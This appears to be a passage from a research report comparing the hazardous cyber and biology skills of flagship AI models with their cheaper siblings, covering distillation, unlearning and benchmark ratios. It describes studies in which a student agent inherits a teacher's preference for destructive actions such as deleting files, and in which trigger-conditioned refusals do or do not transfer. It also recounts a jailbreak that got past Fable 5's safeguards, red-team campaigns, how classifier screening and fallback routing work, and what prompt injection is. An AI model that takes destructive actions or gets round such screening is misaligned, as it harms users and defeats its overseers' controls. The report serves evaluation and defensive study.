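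Another model in the family that starts from random weights can still learn the suppressed subject from its own training text. In the experiments, the randomly initialized students trained only on the teacher's probabilities. If they had also trained on the real next words, as in the mixture that Lu and Liu recommend, the Korean documents would have taught them Korean whatever the teacher predicted. To get the benefit that Lee and colleagues found, a developer would have to train by pure distillation or filter the hazardous documents out of the ordinary text, which is some of the work that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

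The effect of size is harder to judge, because the fresh students were exactly as large as their teachers. A smaller model in the same family has less capacity, so it might keep even less of a suppressed skill. But small students can still inherit knowledge. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found that students less than half the size of their teacher improved on science questions that the teacher had studied.

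Some skills are also harder to separate than others. Unlearning Korean hardly affected the bilingual model's English, which has little in common with it. Arithmetic operations are more closely related, and when Maximizing Entropy cut multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, it also cut addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Writing exploits draws on ordinary programming, so it is probably more like the arithmetic case than the Korean one.

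The scheme also depends on unlearning the skill before distilling, and none of the developer statements quoted earlier describes that sequence. If a developer distils first and then suppresses the skill in the flagship, the cheaper model has already learned from an unsuppressed teacher.

### Tendencies that pass through unrelated data

Lee and colleagues' argument depends on a student learning only what the teacher's outputs show. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls as well.

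*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation. Suppose the teacher and the student start as identical copies, and a little extra training moves the teacher's weights in some direction. Under suitable conditions, when the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on any text, including numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction, so it acquires some of whatever else changed in the teacher. The effect should therefore depend on a shared starting point. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

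Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. They trained many small students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how often a student came to favour that animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs between copies of the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. It also happened in 19% of runs between models that differed in both starting weights and training data order, though the typical increase was only 0.8 points. Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage when students instead matched the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written.

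AI agents may also pass on harmful habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file or terminating an account. This teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, like listing directories and producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched a long list of words like "remove" and "purge", then trained a student, another copy of the Llama model, on the rest. They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, where it could either destroy something or choose a milder option such as archiving it. The student chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

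Some of that increase came from the style of the training plans. The biased teacher wrote very short plans that went straight to a single action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes jump to a destructive one. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control student on plans in the same format from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. The control student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, where the agents could look around before acting and their actions took effect, the student of the destructive teacher was still 20.0 points above the control. However, repeated training runs varied widely, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the ambiguous tasks. The average shows that the habit can pass through filtered data, but it doesn't reliably predict how strongly any one student will have it.

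Training changed what the student chose to do when the instructions left deletion up to it. It didn't teach the student a new skill, since the original Llama model could already call the deletion tool. The student's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed close to the original's, and it mostly obeyed when a prompt forbade deletion.

Tendencies can also pass to a student through a teacher's answers to ordinary science and mathematics questions, which is closer to how developers distil models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to risk harm to people to reach a goal and one more inclined to avoid that risk. Both answered science and mathematics questions, and students built from different starting models trained only on the correct answers. The students were then tested on management scenarios in which the efficient choice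 put people at risk. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful choice 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The effect was weaker and less regular with a pair of Mistral teachers. Further training on preferred answers made the students more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the unmodified Qwen model.

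More training data can bring out a tendency that a small trial would miss. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with an "evil" system prompt write only numbers. Students trained on 10,000 of these examples gave unsafe answers to open questions 10.7% of the time, and students trained on 40,000 did so 33.7% of the time. The rate for a control student was 2.0%.

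Neither study found that students became consistently more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Tang and Yen's students showed no steady pattern on two standard tests of refusal. Dong and colleagues' students were about as likely as before to begin an answer to a harmful request with a refusal. A sibling's general attitude to harm and its habit of refusing therefore need separate measurements, and neither shows how well it could write an exploit.

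### Skills that pass through unrelated data

The evidence on skills is thinner, and the effects are mostly weaker. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that no language model could have learned before. They trained a Qwen model on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The trained model then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. They removed all digits and any words connected with the task from these responses, then trained a copy of the original Qwen model on them.

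The models' scores are R² values, which measure the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average. The teacher reached 0.92. A student that matched the teacher's output probabilities reached 0.38, which beats the 0.27 of a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. So part of an entirely new skill passed to the student through unrelated words. But a student that trained only on the teacher's written text learned only to answer with four numbers, and scored 0.00.

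Training on text alone strengthened a skill that the student already had. The original Qwen model counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time, and fine-tuning raised the teacher's accuracy above 95%. Students trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1% with a common fine-tuning method and 59.8% with a less common one, which adjusts only the part of the model that relates words to each other. The larger gain was about half of the teacher's. A student from a different family, NVIDIA's Nemotron, gained nothing measurable from the same kind of data, although it learned to count letters easily when Dubiński and colleagues taught it directly.

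Dong and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Students trained on number sequences from a teacher that had trained on school mathematics problems scored higher on those problems and on a harder set. The gains shrank when the sequences no longer matched their prompts, which suggests that practice with numbers was not the only cause.

To study whether knowledge transfers, Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that included those later used as the test. They then trained students on 3,000 unrelated outputs from those teachers. Students trained on ordinary answers gained an average of 4.8 percentage points on the test, and students trained only on number sequences gained 3.2.

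The result for number sequences is weaker than it looks. The test has 198 questions, so 3.2 points is about six more correct answers, and most of the experiments were single training runs. In a check with the smallest student, number sequences from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA raised the score by 2.0 points, while those from the trained teacher raised it by 3.5, a difference of three questions. The check was more convincing on ARC-Challenge, a larger science test whose questions the teacher had not seen. The same student scored 56.3% on it after training on number sequences from a trained teacher and 47.4% after training on those from an untrained one. The Gemma students hardly changed on that test, but the larger one already scored near 90% and had little room to improve.

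A teacher's probabilities can also reveal facts that nobody meant to share. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small teacher networks to memorise a list of facts, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for only some of them. The student also did better than chance on the facts it had not seen.

These findings don't contradict Lee and colleagues, because the teachers differed. Every teacher that passed on a skill could still use it, and most had just been trained heavily on it. Lee and colleagues distilled teachers that had unlearned the skill and were nearly useless at it. The students learned to match those teachers' full output probabilities on Korean text, which should leak more of the skill than number sequences would, yet they still relearned it slowly. This evidence suggests that hidden transfer is mainly a concern when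 the flagship still has the skill and a refusal or classifier blocks its use.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded frontier model can close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry skill between that open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

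### Refusals that do not travel with the skill

Mansurov and colleagues also tested whether refusals pass to a student as readily as knowledge does. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular word or number, and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger appeared. They then trained students on the teachers' outputs for prompts unrelated to refusing.

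Students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.7% of prompts with the trigger, slightly less than the 2.2% refused by models with no exposure to the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's output probabilities refused far more often, up to 85.5% of the time. Both methods transferred knowledge of the science questions.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each trait affects the outputs. Training on a whole subject shifts a teacher's outputs a little almost everywhere, so even a sample of its text reflects the change. A rule that applies only when a trigger appears barely changes ordinary answers. The teacher's full probabilities can still reveal the rule, because they include the small chances of words the teacher never wrote. Dang and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a teacher agent to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students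 inherited none of the habit, though that teacher had also learned it less strongly.

The amount of text may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences picked up some of the habit. A student trained on text alone showed it only after about 3.4 million examples, and at its peak answered in French on 17% of the relevant prompts. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, so their near-zero result for text might not hold in a commercial training run, which would use far more.

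Like these triggered refusals, ordinary safety refusals should appear only with a certain kind of request. But dangerous requests are a broad category with a shared meaning, unlike an arbitrary trigger word. If the two kinds of refusal are similar enough, training a sibling on the flagship's written answers to harmless prompts will pass on few of the flagship's refusals, so an evaluator should ask how the developer taught the sibling to refuse.

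## Comparing the sibling's skills with the flagship's

A developer can measure a sibling's offensive skills directly, whatever the sibling inherited. But the scores help assess a claim of suppression only if the flagship was given the same tests under the same conditions, and published scores often aren't comparable in this way.

### The same tasks, with safeguards off

Safeguards can lower a model's score even when its weights are unchanged. Claude Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5 but tends to score slightly lower. Digital Applied (2026), reviewing Anthropic's system card for the two models, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8.

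Developers usually switch off their safeguards for cyber tests to avoid this problem, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the practice as standard. Anthropic switched them off for Opus 5's cyber capability tests. But disabling a classifier doesn't undo refusal training, so a model may still decline some tasks. In biology, Anthropic therefore tested several versions of Opus 5, including the helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test.

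The tasks and the scoring also have to match, and they can differ even when the test has the same name. Anthropic ran nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, on Opus 5, which solved 33.7%. Irregular ran 11 on GPT-5.6 Sol with its own scaffold, and Sol averaged 28%, so these scores can't be used to rank the models. On ExploitBench, OpenAI credits a model with every step it achieved in any of five attempts, while Anthropic calculates its equivalent percentage from three attempts chosen at random.

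Public leaderboards need the same caution. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 simulated web applications. In late November it listed 22 solved by Opus 5, 12 by Sol and none by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. An evaluator can't treat these counts as levels of skill without knowing how many attempts the safeguards stopped. Haiku's zero doesn't rule out partial skill either, because BB Arena counts an application as solved only when the model proves all four stages of the attack.

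### What the cyber tests measure

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that most earlier tests only required a model to show that a flaw exists, typically by crashing the program. A crash shows that an attacker can reach the flaw. To do harm, the attacker usually has to use the flaw to control the program's memory, get past its defences and make it run code the attacker chooses.

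Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measures both finding flaws and exploiting them. The model receives about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. It earns 0.2 for causing a memory-related crash, more for gaining control over what the program writes to memory, and 1.0 for taking over the program's execution flow. The share of targets scoring above zero therefore measures finding, and the number of perfect scores measures exploitation.

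Three other tests start from known flaws and concentrate on exploitation:

- **Firefox 147** gives the model 50 categories of crash in an old version of the browser, without some of the browser's usual defences. The model must choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that copies a secret file. It makes five attempts from each category, or 250 in all.
- **ExploitBench** uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It divides exploitation into 16 steps that a program can check, the last of which is running arbitrary code.
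- **ExploitGym** has 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives no credit for partial progress. In Anthropic's runs, each model also judged whether its own exploit had used the intended flaw, which is a weakness in the scoring.

CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack whose stages depend on each other, and recover when something goes wrong. The attack takes place in a simulated network with monitoring and simulated employees. A model that is good at writing exploits could still do badly because it loses track of the plan.

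### Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports results for both the sibling and the flagship on all of these tests, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The last column of the table divides Opus 5's result by Mythos 5's.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 ÷ Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
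| Full ExploitBench exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
| Full Firefox exploits, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| Complete OSS-Fuzz exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The shares are simple ratios (131 ÷ 221 is 0.59, for example) that Anthropic doesn't publish as a metric. They don't show that Opus 5 once had all of Mythos 5's skills and lost some, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how the two models are related.

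Opus 5 scores between 31% and 99% as high as the flagship, depending on the measure. Both extremes come from OSS-Fuzz, so the same test could support a claim either that the sibling is almost as dangerous as the flagship or that it is less than a third as dangerous. Averaging the five percentages wouldn't help, because they measure different abilities and an attacker may need only one of them.

Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5 mainly in the final stages of building an exploit. On Firefox, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts, 97% as many as Mythos 5's 225. On ExploitBench, when the test software encouraged models to keep going, Opus 5 completed an average of 10.14 of the 16 steps, 94% of Mythos 5's average of 10.80. A test that gives credit for intermediate steps will therefore make the two models look closer than a test that counts only finished exploits.

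The 31% is the least certain of these shares because it compares only 4 successes with 13. If successes are independent, rare events, the usual approximation gives a 95% range for the true share of about 10% to 94%. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the difference is believable because the other exploitation tests show a difference in the same direction.

The Firefox counts are larger, but the attempts are less independent than they look, because a model can keep returning to the same few flaws. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier flagship Mythos Preview, reports that the model produced full exploits in 72.4% of attempts. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, that fell to 4.4%, although the model still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts. Opus 5's 59% share may therefore reflect how reliably it exploits a couple of easy flaws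 more than how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

A high share can also be misleading, because two models will get similar scores on a test that is easy for both, even if one is much more skilled. The research group Epoch AI makes this point about Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which looked similar on tests where both scored close to the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap between them in exploit development. The 99% for finding flaws could partly reflect such a ceiling, if most of the remaining OSS-Fuzz targets are very hard for any model.

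### Attacks that need no new exploit

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a much smaller difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 than most of Anthropic's tests did. It ran an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model attacks from start to finish, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are similarly capable of attacking small business networks with weak security, once they have a foothold inside.

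On the first range, a corporate network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a rate comparable to that of the two Mythos models. The second, Doing Life, is similar but adds basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it, and Opus 5 got the furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, but it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. On the third, a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished it.

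The ranges contain common weaknesses like outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can often get through such a network by recognising and linking known problems, without being good at building exploits for a well-defended browser. A criminal attacking a small company may gain little from using the flagship instead of the sibling, even though the flagship produces three times as many complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz.

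Nobody defended the simulated networks while the model attacked them, and the model didn't have to choose a target or break in from outside. The result therefore can't show that the two models would do equally well against a large organisation with a security team.

### How the gap has changed

In early 2026, the sibling's score relative to the flagship's differed even more between finding flaws and exploiting them. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model reproduces known flaws, Anthropic reported 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, which puts Opus 4.6 at 81% of the flagship's score. But on an earlier version of ExploitGym, with 898 tasks, Cheng and colleagues counted 15 successes for Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview, or about 10% as many. CyberGym results alone would therefore have understated the gap in exploitation. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its Opus 5 tests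 because the best models were near the maximum score.

The next model, Opus 4.7, did well on at least one exploitation test even though Anthropic had experimented with reducing its cyber skills. Cheng and colleagues gave several Claude models 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, each with a flaw that someone had exploited in real life. Mythos Preview could exploit all 12, stealing a simulated $35 million. Only one other Claude model in the test, Opus 4.7, could exploit the contract called Truebit. This is a single contract, and the test had no version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction for comparison, but the result does show that the model still had some fairly advanced exploitation skill after whatever Anthropic did.

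The sibling's largest jump came between Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. Full Firefox exploits rose from 8.8% of attempts to 52.4%, and full ExploitBench exploits rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and Quartz (2026) reports that it took the same approach with Opus 4.8. If so, the sibling improved this much in two months without a change in Anthropic's policy on cyber training. Withholding that training may have slowed the growth of the skill, but it didn't prevent it.

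After that, the flagship moved ahead and the sibling caught up. On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox and ExploitGym. Opus 5.5 came three weeks later and scored at least as high as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, though Anthropic saw no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities. Evaluators therefore need a new ratio of the sibling's score to the flagship's for each new pair, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the November flagship.

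### Biology

In biology, by contrast, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests. On SecureBio's virology questions, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Opus 5's typical result was slightly better and its runs varied less.

These small differences are not reliable. When Anthropic reran the virology test with updated software, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Opus 5's score went from 105% of Mythos 5's to 93%, though neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences between the two versions of the test meaningful, and an evaluator should treat the models as tied.

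Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 weaker at developing novel biological weapons because of how it handles longer, less structured work. In the clearest example, a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and another delivered no designs and produced no output for its last eight hours. Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

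The RNA test shows a milder version of this pattern. When Anthropic gave both models much more time and eight earlier attempts to learn from, Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on every measure but one.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The protein experiment consisted of one run of Mythos 5 and two runs of an early version of Opus 5. The failure came from work habits rather than a lack of biological knowledge, so a later version of the model, a better scaffold or an attentive user might correct it. Anthropic did not run trials with human participants or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous help. It considered them unnecessary because it judged that Opus 5 did not advance beyond Mythos 5, but those tests were the most likely to show whether that judgement was right.

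Anthropic's later tests with people suggest that automated scores can miss a gap between the sibling and the flagship. Anthropic had found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in biology. In November it reported an exercise in which teams used a model for up to 16 hours on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. By this estimate, Opus 5.5 saved a little over half as much work as Mythos 5.2. These figures are graders' guesses about different reports, though, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

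### GPT-5.6 by size

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family allows a comparison across three sizes. OpenAI mostly plots results as curves of performance against reasoning effort, so the order of the models is often clearer than the exact gap between them.

In cybersecurity, the models rank by size. Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string. Terra scored below Sol but above the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4. The ranking was similar on ExploitGym, with Terra near GPT-5.5 and Luna near GPT-5.4. All three models did slightly better than earlier generations on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

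Outside testers examined Sol but not Terra. Their results for GPT-5.5, which Terra resembles on ExploitGym, give a rough idea of what to expect from Terra. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Irregular found that the two models differed by only about 3 percentage points on CyScenarioBench. If Terra also resembles GPT-5.5 on these tests, it would be far behind Sol on The Last Ones and close to it on CyScenarioBench, but this guess isn't reliable without testing Terra.

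Size made less difference in biology:

| Test | Best GPT-5.6 score | Expert benchmark | Position of the three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | Sol, 55.5% | 31% | All above it |
| Errors in published protocols | Sol, 43.5% | 54% | All below it |
| Tacit knowledge, counting refusals as correct | Terra, 84.1% | 80% | Terra above it |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Sol, 48.0% | 36.4% | Sol above it |

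Luna's exact score on the virology test is not available, but it is above 31% and no higher than Sol's 55.5%, so it is at least 56% of the flagship's. Luna also beat the average human expert, at a fraction of Sol's price. Terra's lead on tacit knowledge may mean very little, because OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated, and counting refusals as correct raises the score of a model that refuses more often.

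### Withheld training or model size

There are two main rival explanations for why Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at exploitation. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, the result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The other explanation is that Opus 5 is a smaller model, and that smaller size hurts exploitation more than other skills. If withheld training causes the gap, a developer can choose to maintain it in future siblings, but if size causes it, the gap may close as smaller models improve.

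The pattern of results is consistent with withheld training. Practice at turning crashes into exploits should help most in the final steps, which is where Opus 5 falls behind. Opus 5 also doesn't seem weaker in general. It scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines many tests, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If smaller size had made Opus 5 worse at everything, its index score should have been lower.

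But this explanation only works if Mythos 5 received cyber training that Opus 5 did not. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If the same is true of Mythos 5, neither model had cyber training, so it can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 received such training. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows that general improvement can greatly raise exploitation scores without deliberate cyber training.

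The GPT-5.6 models somewhat support the size explanation. OpenAI describes Terra and Luna as smaller than Sol and doesn't attribute their lower cyber scores to withheld training. Yet scores across the three models fall with size, including on ExploitGym, which counts only finished exploits. This is weak evidence about Opus 5, because the three models may differ in training as well as size, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of either Claude model.

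Opus 5's trouble with long tasks may also have a cause that isn't specific to cyber training. Mowshowitz notes that on ExploitGym it does well with a two-hour limit but falls behind Mythos 5 at six hours. It also fell behind in the long protein project, and Anthropic's statement about withheld training doesn't cover biology. A smaller model might be worse at staying on course in long tasks. But the UK institute's results count against this explanation, because its ranges also require long chains of actions, and Opus 5 kept up with the flagship on The Last Ones.

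A small general weakness could also produce a large gap at the end of a long task. Suppose an exploit has five stages, and the sibling succeeds 80% as often as the flagship at each one. It would then complete about 33% as many exploits (0.8⁵). The sibling's actual figure of about 31% therefore doesn't show that it lacks a particular skill. The near-equal scores for finding flaws seem to be evidence against a weakness at every stage, but a ceiling on that part of the test could hide a difference.

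A developer could separate the two explanations by training a large and a small model with cyber practice, and a large and a small model without it. All four should learn from the same general text, and the models without cyber practice should get an equal amount of ordinary programming practice instead. None should learn from another model's outputs, since distillation could pass the skill on. The developer would then run the same exploitation tests on all four with safeguards off.

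For example, the large models might produce full Firefox exploits in 88% of attempts with cyber practice and 80% without it, and the small ones in 60% and 52%. Size would then account for 28 percentage points and practice for 8. If the results were 88% and 55% for the large models and 85% and 52% for the small ones, practice would account for 33 points and size for 3. Practice might also help one size much more than the other, in which case neither size nor practice alone would explain the results.

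Four full training runs would be very expensive, and much smaller models might not be useful substitutes. Even Sonnet 5, a commercial model, produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, so tiny models would probably all score zero. Testing saved versions of the flagship would be cheaper, and Anthropic already evaluates several versions of a model during training. If Mythos 5 received cyber practice in a distinct late stage, a version saved just before that stage would be the same size but lack the practice. Comparing it with the finished model would show how much that stage added, though the developer would have to account for any other training done at the same time.

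## Testing suppression with jailbreaks, tools and longer runs

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a suppressed skill without changing the model's weights, but this takes two separate tests. The first checks whether a user can get round the block, so the evaluator leaves every safeguard on and plays the attacker. The second measures how much skill the model shows when nothing blocks it, so the evaluator switches the safeguards off and helps the model as much as possible, including with good tools and plenty of time. Mixing the two, for example by giving a model behind classifiers one short attempt at each task, can produce a low score with no way to tell whether the classifiers, the short attempt or a lack of skill caused it.

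### How Fable 5 and Opus 5 screen requests

Anthropic screens cyber requests to Fable 5 and Opus 5 in two stages. First, a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's activations. It passes anything suspicious to a separate, slower language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The classifier uses the probe's verdict to help decide whether to block the conversation.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. The rules for the two models differed slightly at launch. Opus 5 let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocked searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

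The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier should reach low-risk material. The blocking also affects tests unrelated to hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic figures showing that the same weights scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes physics simulations and formal proofs. Mowshowitz reports that on another general test, the classifiers intervened 42% of the time for Fable 5 and only 5% for Opus 5.

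When a request is blocked, Fable 5 either refuses or hands it to a fallback model. *Behold Mythos!* describes this choice as a setting and says users see a message when the weaker model takes over. The fallback for cyber requests is Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tested a second fallback, Opus 5, for requests about biology and AI research.

### The June 2026 export controls

Fable 5 was taken off the market three days after its release on 9 June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security.

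Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the US government then applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which meant that the company had to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable 5's worldwide return the next day.

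Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The classifier did not change what the model can do. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, but the classifier detects requests to do so and sends them elsewhere.

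The 99% figure covers one technique, so it isn't an estimate of how often Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. Even with that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects whatever gets through to lack the detail an attacker needs. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so it may notice someone who keeps trying. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

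Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak exposed anything dangerous. It ran the same tasks on Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model. This is a good argument that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is less reassuring about the cheaper models, because even Haiku 4.5 could write a working demonstration for at least one real flaw.

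Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks it works for. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.
- **Ease of weaponization** depends on how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
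- **Discoverability** is how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

Scoring the first criterion, capability gain, requires testing the cheaper models in the same family. If one of them gives the same help without a jailbreak, the gain is close to zero, but only because that help is already available at a lower price.

### How well the blocks have held

Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic tested the model's safeguards with an automated attacker. The attacker was a helpful-only model that could call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per task and learn from each blocked attempt. A program checked whether the attacker had achieved a specific harmful goal in a sealed environment. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5.

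Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use. The security company Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to seek information on 200 harmful or dual-use subjects and got useful answers on two, both dual-use. These results are encouraging, but a well-funded group could work for much longer than 74 hours, and Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

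Trajectory Labs' partial successes show why testing one model at a time isn't enough. Four of its sessions ended with a working exploit, and in all four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. It may be right, but testing this would require giving the same testers the same tasks with only the weaker model. If they did much worse, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something important despite its block.

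Refusal training should be tested separately from classifiers, because a strong classifier can mask weak refusal training. Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious requests in its coding tool, ten times each, with the extra safeguards off. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each refused 90.7% of the time, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3%, and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The gap between Opus 5 and the others amounts to about four of the 61 requests, so it may not be meaningful. With refusal training alone, Opus 5 failed to refuse about one malicious request in six, and the other models about one in ten.

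### Attacks on the fallback model

The September tests also show what can happen after the handover. Anthropic measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. For the first time, Anthropic left the cyber and biology classifiers and the fallback models switched on. The table shows which model was answering when attacks succeeded without Anthropic's additional prompt injection detectors in place.

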